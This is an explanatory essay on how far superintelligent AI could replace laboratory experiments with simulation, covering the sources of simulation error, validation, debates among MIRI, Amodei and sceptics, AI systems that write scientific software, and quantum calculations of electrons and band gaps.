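# How far superintelligent AI could replace experiments with simulation in biology and physics

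## What a simulation is and why its predictions go wrong

A computer simulation takes a description of a system and a rule for its behaviour, and computes a prediction of what the system will do. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists began using simulations just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and the method has since spread to most of the sciences and to engineering. Simulation is attractive because a crash test destroys a car and a clinical trial takes years, while a simulation can run again the next day with one number changed. How many experiments simulation could replace, if AI systems much more capable than people built the simulators, depends a great deal on why simulations go wrong now.

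Every simulation has a starting state, a rule and a computed result. For a storm, the starting state is the temperature, pressure and wind at each point of a grid, the rule is a set of equations for moving air, and the result is the same quantities at a later time. The computer usually calculates the result in small steps, applying the rule at each one. The result approximates the exact solution of the equations to an acceptable accuracy.

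Simulations differ in how much of the rule comes from basic physics. A first-principles simulation starts from physical laws, with few or no values fitted to the system under study. Eclipse predictions come close to this, because astronomers compute them from the law of gravitation and the measured positions and masses of the Sun, Earth and Moon. Coarse-graining means replacing many small parts with fewer, larger ones that take less computing to simulate. Ordinary weather forecasting depends on it. The boxes of the forecast grid are too big to show a single small cloud, so forecasters use a simpler formula for the average effect of the clouds in each box. A surrogate model, usually a neural network, learns to reproduce the output of a slower simulation or of experiments. Some of the newest weather forecasts come from surrogates that learned from past weather records how one day's weather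 map turns into the next.

First-principles simulation is not necessarily more reliable than the other kinds. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a US National Research Council study of how far to trust simulations, explains that modelling every scale directly takes a lot of computation and adds parameters for the small scales, often in conditions where nobody has measured them well. The uncertainty from those parameters can outweigh the gain in fidelity, meaning how closely the output matches measurement for a stated quantity and range of conditions. Coarse-graining takes less computation, but modellers have to invent a formula for whatever the simulation leaves out, and they usually tune it on problems whose answers they already know. A surrogate inherits the errors of whatever it learned from and adds some of its own.

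### Five sources of error

A simulation's prediction can be inaccurate because of wrong or incomplete equations, unknown parameters, unknown starting and surrounding conditions, numerical approximation, or real randomness. A falling ball can illustrate all five.

de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Physics from Data*, analysed video of assorted balls falling about 35 metres from a bridge in Vancouver. Take their tennis ball, which weighed 57 grams and had a radius of 3.3 centimetres. Gravity speeds it up and the air holds it back, so its downward speed $v$ changes at the rate

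$$\frac{dv}{dt} = g - \frac{\rho A C_D}{2m}\,v^2$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), $\rho$ is the density of the air (1.211 kg/m³ at that day's temperature), $A$ is the cross-sectional area of the ball and $m$ is its mass. The drag coefficient, $C_D$, depends on the object's shape and surface, and is roughly 0.5 for a ball at these speeds. The simulation starts the ball at rest at 35 metres and uses the equation to update its speed and height over each short interval until the height reaches zero. With very short intervals, the predicted landing time is 2.96 seconds. The results below come from changing one thing at a time.

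| Source of error | Change to the calculation | Predicted landing time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete equations | No air resistance | 2.67 s |
| Unknown parameters | Drag coefficient of 0.4, or of 0.6 | 2.90 s, or 3.02 s |
| Unknown starting and surrounding conditions | Bridge half a metre higher | 2.99 s |
| | Hand moving down at 0.5 m/s on release | 2.91 s |
| | Steady updraught of 1 m/s | 3.02 s |
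| Numerical approximation | Steps of 0.1 s, simplest method | 3.00 s |
| Real randomness | Drag on this one drop 2% above average | 2.97 s |

Leaving out the air causes the largest error, and thinking alone can fix it, because the physics of drag is in the textbooks. Errors are harder to fix when the missing term is in no textbook. Physicists have usually discovered such gaps through a measurement that didn't fit their theory, as when Mercury's orbit departed from Newtonian predictions and general relativity later accounted for the difference. Model error is the error that would remain even if the computer solved the equations exactly, and the National Research Council considers it the most difficult part of judging a simulation. Often, little of it comes from the basic laws. In the council's example of an aluminium rod hitting an aluminium plate, conservation of mass, momentum and energy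 introduce very little uncertainty. The uncertainty comes from the further assumption that metal under the pressure of the impact behaves like a viscous fluid.

The drag coefficient is hard to determine from the video. The tennis ball's top speed was 22.0 m/s in the footage but 19.7 m/s in the calculation above. Lowering the coefficient to about 0.3 would close the gap. But the same video gave the golf ball a top speed of 26.6 m/s, and an object released from rest at 35 metres would reach only 26.2 m/s even without air resistance. There must therefore have been an error in the height, the release or the camera, and it may also explain part of the tennis ball's gap. Better analysis of the footage might narrow this down, but a tripod and a better range finder would help more. (Whether the available measurements can determine a parameter even in principle is the question of identifiability.)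 When de Silva and colleagues used an algorithm to find the law of motion from the footage, it estimated a different gravitational acceleration for each ball, ranging from 6.7 to 9.8 m/s², and for several balls it got the sign of the drag wrong, so that the air sped them up. A simulation of the airflow could supply the coefficient instead, but it would require a scan of the ball's felt.

The starting and surrounding conditions are specific to each drop, and reasoning cannot recover them if nobody recorded them. The bridge team's range finder was accurate to half a metre, and nobody measured the wind along the ball's path. A calculation can still show which measurements are worth making. Here, the speed of the hand and the updraught each affect the prediction about twice as much as the half-metre uncertainty in height.

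Numerical approximation is the source of error that more computing power reduces most easily. Cutting the step from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds reduces the error from 0.034 seconds to about 0.003 but takes ten times as much computation, and better methods achieve the same reduction with less. The extra computation is trivial for a ball but can be infeasible for a large molecule or a turbulent flow, which is why people coarse-grain. Bugs in the code also fall into this category, and more careful programming removes them.

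Chance also causes error. The same ball, dropped twice by the same person from the same height on the same day, could take substantially different times to land. Much of the difference probably comes from unrecorded variation in the release and the wind, not true randomness. But the air behind a falling ball also breaks up into swirls, and in such chaotic motion, disturbances too small to measure grow until they affect the fall. The 2% in the table is an assumed figure to give a sense of scale. No amount of thought can remove this error for a single drop, though a good simulation can still predict the spread over many drops.

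The same probability can come from chance or from ignorance, with quite different implications. The National Research Council gives the example of a stockpile in which each weapon has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If uneven manufacturing is the cause, about a tenth of the weapons will fail. If instead there is a one-in-ten chance that the science behind the design is wrong, the weapons will either all work or all fail. Running a simulation thousands of times averages out random variation in manufacturing but doesn't correct mistaken science.

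### Validation and extrapolation

Validation means comparing a simulation's predictions with measurements that nobody used to build or tune it. It is easiest when the predicted event repeats. In Norman, Oklahoma, 90% of daily high temperatures fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service forecast made the day before. When the prediction was simply that each day's high would match the previous day's, 90% fell within 14°F. A year of daily comparisons is enough to establish this difference, and nobody has to understand how the forecast works to make them.

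Most experiments that people would like to skip, however, involve conditions nobody has tried. Predicting what happens in conditions unlike those on which a model was built or tested is extrapolation, and a good record inside the tested range is weak support for it. The council gives the example of using a 60-metre tower to predict a fall from 100 metres. A model with gravity and no air, calibrated on a bowling ball falling from 10 to 50 metres, predicts the 60-metre drop well but fails for a basketball and a baseball. Adding a correction proportional to the height of the drop makes the model fit. But real balls eventually fall at a constant speed, and balls in the corrected model never do, so its predictions for long falls are suspect even if it matches the short ones well.

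de Silva and colleagues met the same problem with real data. They fitted four equations of increasing complexity to each drop, and all four matched the observed fall fairly well. Extended to 15 seconds, the four forecasts had separated clearly by the sixth or seventh second, and the most complex one sent the golf ball off to infinity. Nothing in the original three seconds of video would have given much warning of this.

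Extrapolation can still work. A correction based on real physics, such as a proper drag term, generally holds over a wider range than one chosen because it fits the data. Learned models have also done better where training data are sparse than critics feared, at least in weather. Earlier evaluations had found serious flaws in AI forecasts of record-breaking weather and severe cyclones, which suggested that such models work only where they have plenty of training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three leading AI weather models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational ones improved cyclone forecasts in several respects. Their advantage over a leading physics-based forecast was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But cyclones recur, so a network can learn from the many already on record.

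It is also hard to tell where the tested range ends. A softball's size and density fall within the range of the tested basketball, baseball and bowling ball, but its surface is different, and the National Research Council leaves open how much extra doubt that should add. When many properties matter, as they do in a living cell, almost any new case falls outside the region that the tested cases enclose. The council concludes that calling a model "validated" is unjustified without stating which quantity it predicts, how accurately, and over what range of conditions.

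### Three grades of anticipating an experiment

How good a simulation has to be depends on what people want to do with the answer, and three grades are worth distinguishing.

Ranking is the least demanding kind of prediction. It means ordering the candidates well enough that fewer need testing. Almost any calculation that includes drag will rank the light, perforated whiffle balls last, and they did land last when dropped from the bridge. Simple ranking rules can mislead, though. Ordering the balls by density works for most of them, but the basketballs, which are not dense, landed about as quickly as the densest ball.

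The next grade is prediction to within the error of the measurement. If the timing has a typical error of 0.1 seconds, the tennis-ball calculation meets this grade even if its drag coefficient is somewhat off. It would fail against a timer accurate to a thousandth of a second, so the grade depends on the instrument as well as the simulation.

At the replacement grade, people trust the simulation enough to skip the experiment. That trust requires a record of success in similar conditions, and it also depends on how serious a mistake would be. It does not always require high precision. If the only question is whether a softball takes more than ten seconds to fall 100 metres, rough bounds on gravity and drag may be enough to answer it.

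### What counts as a superintelligent system

A superintelligent system is an AI far better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, but still bound by physical law and finite computing power. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use a stronger definition, which allows arbitrarily high cognitive ability or arbitrarily large computing resources, and point out that any limit on such a system also applies to every less capable one. They accept that some of the small uncertainties in a prediction could be reduced, which would keep it reliable for a little longer, but argue that others, such as quantum uncertainty at the scale of atoms, cannot. In the tennis ball example, a superintelligent system would get the equation and the arithmetic right and would know which measurement it needed, but it could not predict the result without that measurement.

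No such system exists in late 2026. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, August 2026), a survey, reports that machines can already automate the individual components of science, including surrogate modelling and the choice of experiments, but that joining them together is still an unsolved problem. King, who has built robots that choose and run their own experiments, still rates human scientists ahead in physical grounding, tacit understanding of experiments and seeing which questions are important.

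## The argument that a superintelligent system could build far better simulators

The case for expecting computation to replace many experiments rests on four premises:

1. Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter.
2. Today's simulators fall far short of the best that those laws and the available computing power allow.
3. Finding better simulators is intellectual work, at which a superintelligent system would excel.
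4. Better simulators would make many experiments unnecessary.

Physicists broadly agree that quantum mechanics and electromagnetism describe the nuclei and electrons in everyday matter, such as a drug, a battery or a cell, and hardly any expect to find a new force there. But a simulation needs more than the right laws, as the tennis ball example showed, and solving the equations may take too much computing. The most important evidence here is therefore how closely feasible quantum calculations match the measured properties of molecules and materials.

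Some subjects have more room for better simulators than others. Protein structure turned out to have a great deal. Weather has less because chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, and the measured prediction horizon gives an idea of how much room is left. Finding better simulators is purely intellectual work only if a system can tell good ones from bad ones without new measurements. AI systems that already write scientific software provide some evidence on whether this is possible.

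Better simulators would make experiments unnecessary only if their predictions were accurate enough to replace them, since predictions that only rank candidates just shorten the list of things to test. The record of engineers and regulators who have dropped a physical test is direct evidence on this claim, as is the record of simulation in drug discovery. Designers still run laboratory tests even when the computation goes well. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had designed proteins that attach to chosen targets, and that the company planned further tests to confirm how many work and how tightly they bind.

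### Thinking in place of testing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, take a strongly optimistic view of what such a system could do, though they think the outcome would be disastrous. In MIRI's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they answer the objection that slow experiments would hold back a fast-thinking AI.

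They start with a shopping trip that takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse doesn't make the trip ten times faster, because the hour in the store remains. (The trip takes 72 minutes, so the gain is a factor of 2.5.) An AI that thought a thousand times faster than people would likewise spend much of its time waiting for results. But they consider the comparison too gloomy, because thinking can also shrink the part that remains. They list six ways:

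- Work out the answer from observations that already exist. They compare this to AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation.
- Find a faster test that is about as reliable.
- Run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel.
- Run many tests at once and untangle the combined results by analysis.
- Build devices that experiment faster. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, for example, order one bacterium that carries the genes to make all of them.
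- Take the ten best guesses, build something that works whichever is right, and skip the test.

Only two of the six methods, working from old observations and building something that would work whichever guess is right, remove the need for an experiment. The other four make experiments cheaper or quicker, so they support the case for faster science more than the case for simulation.

Some of these trades have exact conditions. Suppose each quick test has a random error of typical size $\sigma$ and also a bias $b$ that every copy of the test shares. The average of $n$ tests is then typically wrong by

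$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Averaging a hundred unbiased quick tests is as good as running one unbiased careful test with a tenth of the random error. But repeating a test doesn't reduce its bias $b$, so extra copies help little once $\sigma^2/n$ is small. If the quick test uses mouse cells and the question is about people, the difference between mice and people is part of $b$, and a million copies would not remove it.

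Combining tests can save more. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium. Number the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and make one mixture for each digit, containing every compound whose number has a 1 in that place. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the compound's number are 1, so ten tests can replace 1,000. The method fails if several compounds work or if they interfere with one another, though better designs can handle some of these cases.

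Building for every guess works when there are few guesses and one device can accommodate them all, as when a satellite carries two clock settings. It doesn't work for a drug molecule, which can have only one structure.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people think more before a test when the test is expensive. Software engineers try things constantly because a failed attempt costs little, while the builders of space probes spend years getting the design right. This is good evidence that thought can replace some testing. But probe builders also shake, heat and freeze their hardware on the ground before launch, so the expense of flights has led them to run other tests as well as think harder. MIRI accepts that the need for data may slow an AI down, but expects it to do so much less than intuition suggests, citing among other things how little data Einstein needed for general relativity.

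### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to be a biologist, rejected both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He proposed asking how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and over what period. This applies the economic concept of marginal return, which is what one more unit of something adds. For example, an air force that is short of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei had in mind an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

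Amodei named five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals live at their own pace, and many experiments must wait for the result of the one before. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose among them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is intrinsic complexity, which includes chaos. He expects that even an extremely powerful AI could generally predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than people and computers do now. The fourth is constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. The fifth is physical laws, which limit how densely engineers can pack transistors and how little energy a computation can use.

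A good simulator would help most when experiments have to wait for slow natural processes, since a simulated mouse could age faster than a real one. It would do little for particle physicists, because they disagree about which rule to put into the simulation, and running each candidate rule faster doesn't show which one is correct.

Amodei expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first, but he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, though never around physical law. For example, it might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, design a bigger accelerator, or improve the clinical trial system. He mentions simulating patients only in passing, as something that might reduce the number of rounds of trials. His forecast of many decades of biological progress in 5–10 years relies much more on new measurement tools and on AI systems that direct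 laboratory work than on simulation.

Readers who discussed Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong thought this too cautious. One objected that he seemed to assume AI systems would stay only slightly smarter than people for years. Another asked how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck was unavoidable when AI systems would put more intellectual labour into the problem than civilisation has put into any topic so far. Amodei had expected AI to keep improving, but he thought the other factors would limit how much that mattered. Nobody can measure the returns to levels of intelligence that don't exist yet, so this part of the dispute depends on judgement about particular bottlenecks.

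### Objections from missing data

In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy Lee responds to a reader, Isaac King, who compared the world to chess. Chess programs became superhuman by playing against themselves, and King argued that an AI could practise in a simulation of the real world because the rules of physics are also fairly simple. Lee agrees that this works for simple mechanical tasks. For example, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation, and the hand could then solve a real Rubik's Cube, with some caveats.

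He doubts that it extends much further. By 2021 Waymo's self-driving software had covered 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. When Lee wrote, its cars crashed much less often than human drivers, but still had trouble with unusual traffic and with directions from police officers. Simulating an officer accurately would require simulating a brain. He argues that the simulator was as good as it was because Waymo had real driving data to check it against.

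Lee's rocket example is closer to ordinary science. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to decide what to leave out, and deciding well requires knowing how rockets fail. For example, fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course. Engineers who already know this can simulate it, but they could also just design the tank to account for it. Lee concludes that engineers must gather real-world data before they can build a realistic simulator, so the simulator can't replace gathering that data.

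The objection is weaker for some failures than for others. Sloshing follows from the ordinary equations of fluids, so a simulation that included a liquid in a moving tank would show it even if nobody was looking for it. A more capable system could include more detail in its simulations, and so would find more of these unexpected problems before launch. Lee also mentions a part with the wrong temperature rating and a missing step on a checklist. These failures don't follow from any equation, so a simulator would need data about factories and people to predict them.

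In biology the sceptics go further, arguing that there are no first principles anyone could compute with, such as gravity provides for planet formation or the equations of moving air provide for weather. Biology involves structures from single molecules to whole bodies and events lasting from femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) to decades. A simulation that followed atoms in steps of one femtosecond would need about $3 \times 10^{23}$ steps to cover ten years. Even if a computer took only a nanosecond to complete each step for every atom in the body, the run would take ten million years.

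The usual reply is that a superintelligent system would coarse-grain instead, as weather forecasters do, with one model for molecules, another for cells and another for organs. That answers the objection about run time, but each model needs its own formulas and parameters. The disagreement is therefore about whether computation can derive them from the level below or biologists have to measure them.

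### Routes to a better simulator

There are at least six ways to improve a simulator, and they reduce different errors.

| Route | What changes | Error it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Faster algorithms | The same equations take less computation | Numerical approximation |
| Better approximations | A more accurate formula replaces a crude one | Wrong or incomplete equations |
| Surrogate models | A trained network replaces a slow calculation | Numerical approximation, by freeing computing time, though the network adds errors of its own |
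| Model discovery from data | An algorithm searches for equations that fit measurements | Wrong or incomplete equations |
| Better linking of scales | A detailed simulation supplies the parameters of a coarser one | Unknown parameters |
| Better hardware | The computer does more work per second or per joule | Numerical approximation |

The table has no row for unknown starting and surrounding conditions. A good simulator can help with those indirectly, as when forecasters use their models to fill the gaps between weather stations, but it needs some observations to work from.

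Faster algorithms are the clearest example of what thought alone can achieve. Numerical error usually shrinks in proportion to $h^p$, where $h$ is the length of the time step and $p$ is the order of the method. The simplest method, the one in the tennis-ball table, has $p = 1$, so steps a tenth as long give a tenth of the error. Around 1900 the mathematicians Carl Runge and Wilhelm Kutta worked out methods with $p = 4$, without needing any experiments. With these methods, steps a tenth as long give about a ten-thousandth of the error, and each step takes only about four times the work.

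Better approximations matter when the exact calculation takes too long. Density functional theory, for example, is the most widely used way to compute the behaviour of electrons in molecules and solids. It works from the overall density of the electrons instead of tracking each one. The method is exact in principle, but nobody knows a usable exact formula for one term in the energy, the exchange–correlation functional. Chemists have proposed hundreds of approximate formulas, and a better one would directly reduce model error.

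Surrogates mainly make simulation faster. A machine-learned force field, for instance, is a network that predicts the forces between atoms, so that chemists need not repeat a quantum calculation at every step. If the quantum calculations it was trained on used a poor functional, the network will reproduce the error.

Model discovery can find terms that nobody thought of, but only if those terms have a detectable effect on the data. Measurement errors can also distort its results, as they did with the drag on the falling balls.

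Linking scales would mean simulating the airflow to compute the tennis ball's drag coefficient, then using that coefficient in the simple equation of motion. This route matters most to the dispute over biology. It can make a measurement unnecessary, but any error in the detailed simulation carries over into the simpler model.

Hardware is still far from its physical limits. In the LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one participant estimated that an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, uses about ten million times the minimum energy that physics requires for conventional computing, which erases information. Another imagined computers a million times more efficient running on $10^{15}$ times today's energy. How much this would help depends on how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem. For one of the most trusted methods in quantum chemistry, it grows as the seventh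 power of the size of the molecule. Ten million times more computation would therefore allow a molecule only ten times larger, and the $10^{21}$-fold increase in the second proposal would allow one a thousand times larger. If an algorithm's computation grew in proportion to size, ten million times more computation would allow a molecule ten million times larger. For problems like this, a better algorithm could help more than any realistic amount of hardware, which is a strong point in favour of the optimists.

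### AI systems that write scientific software

AI systems already pursue several of these routes. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system called ERA, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. A user gives ERA a problem, some data and a way to score a solution. A language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and the model then rewrites one of the programs so far in the hope of a better score. To choose which program $u$ to rewrite next, ERA picks the one with the highest value of

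$$R(u) + c\,\frac{1}{|T|}\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + V(u)}$$

where $R(u)$ reflects how the program's score ranks among all of them, $|T|$ is the number of programs so far, $V(u)$ counts how often the search has visited that program or its descendants, $N$ is the total of those counts and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours good programs and the second favours neglected ones, so the search can return to an old idea when a newer one stalls. Scores usually stop rising after 300 to 1,000 programs.

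One test used single-cell data, which show which genes are active in individual cells. Technical differences between laboratories can hide the biology in these data, and nearly 300 software tools exist to remove those differences. ERA tuned its programs on one dataset, and the researchers then scored them on six others with about 1.7 million cells. Of 87 methods ERA produced, 40 beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The best improved on the top published score by 14%, largely by combining two existing methods in a way nobody had before.

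Another test was forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. Over the 2024–25 season, ERA's forecasts had an average error score of 26 (lower is better), against 29 for the combined forecast that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates. The study was retrospective, so ERA did not have to forecast live as the other teams did. ERA also rebuilt eight teams' models from short descriptions, and six of the rebuilt versions beat the originals. The two that did worse lacked outside data that the original teams had used, and better code did not make up for the missing data.

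Neither task involved simulating a cell or a virus from its underlying laws. ERA found programs that predict well from data, and each program could be scored. Aygün and colleagues distinguish between improving a predictive model and making a scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about causes and theory. They expect rapid acceleration in fields where machines can score the solutions.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is a similar system. A language model alters the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Its early successes included recovering about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources through better scheduling, and setting a record by arranging 593 spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions (AIwire, 2025). A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*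 (2026) listed results closer to simulation. The chemistry software company Schrödinger had used it to make training and running machine-learned force fields about four times faster. A neural network that proposes settings for power grids found workable solutions more than 88% of the time, up from 14%. Google's quantum processor could run molecular simulations using circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. These figures come from Google and its customers, but others have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

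A program can score the spheres using only arithmetic, by checking that none of them overlap. By contrast, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

The most dramatic speed-up comes from AI development itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which each new model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends heavily on how much slack the starting code contains, and warns against reading it as a real-world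 training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative and shows very fast progress at improving code towards a fixed target.

AI agents have done worse at research without a fixed target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for running experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a top conference. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the original ones, then dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious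 goals within ten hours and finished with over half of their model budget unspent. When other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out flaws in the design, the agents added caveats and carried on. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Still, the agents could run all their experiments on a computer, so slow physical experiments cannot explain the failure. Building a better simulator also requires choosing what to test and recognising dead ends. A superintelligent system would by definition be good at both, so the result is better evidence about how close we are to such a system than about what it could do.

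### Faster code and model error

A speed-up of 52 times does not by itself correct wrong equations. In the tennis-ball calculation, using the extra speed to take shorter steps would remove nearly all of the numerical error, but the 0.29-second error in landing time from leaving out the air would remain. Speed does reduce model error when modellers chose a crude formula only to save computation. For example, a forecaster with enough extra computing can use a grid fine enough to represent individual clouds, and then no longer needs a formula for their average effect.

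Correctness checks have a related weakness when they compare a new program with existing software rather than with observations. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that calculates how matter and radiation developed in the early universe. The target was to agree to within 0.1% with CLASS, a standard program for these calculations, because CLASS typically agrees that closely with the other standard program, CAMB. Digital Watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing* reports that after several days of work, the new code agreed with CLASS to better than 1%. That is impressive programming, but if the standard programs left out some real effect, the new one could leave it out too and still pass. Agents also increasingly choose the methods and interpret the results, and *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (2026) calls for ways to test and trace those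 decisions as well as the code.

A high score may not carry over to other conditions either. In another project that Anthropic describes, Claude agents worked on how well a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

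AI agents have nevertheless made some progress on reducing model error. *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation* (Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a search by language-model agents for better functionals for density functional theory. With about 400 attempts each, an older evolutionary method failed to improve on its starting formula, while the agents found formulas whose error on held-back data was 0.10–0.13 kilocalories per mole lower. The gain is modest, since chemists often treat an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole as good accuracy. In practical use, a functional also helps determine the electron density from which it computes the energy, and a formula that fits fixed densities well can fail at this. The agents' best formula still outperformed ωB97M-V, a leading functional, in this harder test.

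The search could succeed because it had reliable energies to score each formula against. Chemists can often compute such energies for small molecules with slower, more accurate quantum methods, so an AI system could generate many more without a laboratory. No slower, more accurate calculation exists for a living cell, so a system searching for a better cell simulator would have to score its attempts against measurements.

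## Simulating electrons and materials from quantum mechanics

The energy of the electrons largely determines whether a reaction happens, whether a crystal holds together and whether it conducts electricity. A more capable system would need reliable energies for large molecules and solids, as well as small molecules, to find better functionals. The main obstacle to obtaining these energies is the amount of computation required.

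### Why the exact problem explodes

Physicists have known the basic equation for electrons in ordinary matter since 1926. For $N$ electrons around fixed nuclei, in units that set the physical constants to one, Schrödinger's equation is

$$\left[-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \nabla_i^2 + \sum_i V(r_i) + \sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{|r_i-r_j|}\right]\Psi(r_1,\dots,r_N) = E\,\Psi(r_1,\dots,r_N)$$

The first term is the electrons' energy of motion, the second is their attraction to the nuclei, and the third is their repulsion from one another. $E$ is the total energy. The wavefunction, $\Psi$, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. The repulsion makes each electron's behaviour depend on where all the others are. Without it, a computer could treat the electrons one at a time.

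Suppose a program stores $\Psi$ on a grid with $K$ points in each dimension. One electron has $K^3$ possible positions, so $N$ electrons have $K^{3N}$ possible arrangements. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Even a crude grid with $K = 10$ needs $10^{84}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are interchangeable, so many of these numbers are copies of others apart from a sign, but about $10^{62}$ different ones remain. Each extra electron multiplies the original count by 1,000, so a computer with a million times more memory could handle only two more electrons.

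### Density functional theory and GW

Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the wavefunction with the electron density $\rho$, which takes only 1,000 numbers on the same crude grid, however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the lowest possible energy is

$$E_0 = \min_{\rho}\left\{\int V(r)\,\rho(r)\,dr + F[\rho]\right\}$$

where $F$ is a universal functional, a rule that turns any density into an energy and is the same for every molecule and material. The usual method splits $F$ into three parts: the energy of motion of imaginary electrons that don't repel each other, the ordinary electrical repulsion of the density with itself, and the approximated term, the exchange–correlation functional, which covers everything else. The program guesses a density, works out the forces that it implies, solves for each electron separately and adds up the results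 to get a new density. It repeats this until the density stops changing. The computation grows roughly as $N^3$.

The simplest approximation, called the local density approximation (LDA), treats each point as if it were inside a uniform gas of electrons. Better ones also use how quickly the density varies, and hybrid functionals mix in a term that depends on the individual electrons and takes more computation.

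DFT predicts band gaps poorly. A band gap is a range of energies that no electron in a material can have, and it determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. Approximate functionals are only part of the problem, since even the exact functional, used in the standard way, would generally give the wrong gap. The GW method instead calculates the energy needed to add or remove an electron, accounting for how the other electrons shift and partly screen its charge. It is usually more accurate, but the conventional computation grows as $N^4$.

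### The band-gap argument

Sceptics have used band gaps to argue that even a superintelligent system could not predict much from the laws of physics alone. Imagine giving such a system the structure of an unfamiliar crystal and asking for its band gap to within 1%. It can't solve the equation exactly, so it must approximate. LDA is often wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, one of the most thorough versions of GW did much better, but it was still out by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. The better method also becomes impractical sooner as the system grows:

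| Electrons | LDA, growing as $N^3$ | GW, growing as $N^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

These illustrative times assume a 128-core computer that takes one minute to simulate 100 electrons in LDA, and they ignore every difference between the methods except the power of $N$. The sceptics conclude that mathematics limits the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time, and that no law of nature guarantees this accuracy will be good enough to be useful.

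The table exaggerates the difficulty of GW. In 2020 the developers of the program BerkeleyGW ran calculations with more than 10,000 electrons in minutes. They used all of Summit, then one of the fastest supercomputers in the world, but the hardware explains only part of the gap between minutes and 19,000 years. Researchers have also found versions of GW whose computing time grows as $N^3$.

A more important weakness is that the size of the exact wavefunction is a poor guide to how good an approximation can be. Real electrons mostly avoid each other in simple, local ways, and a method that exploits this can skip nearly all of the $K^{3N}$ numbers. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee et al., 2022) applied such a method to chains of carbon and hydrogen. The computation appeared to grow only in proportion to chain length, while the error per carbon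 atom, compared with experiment, stayed constant.

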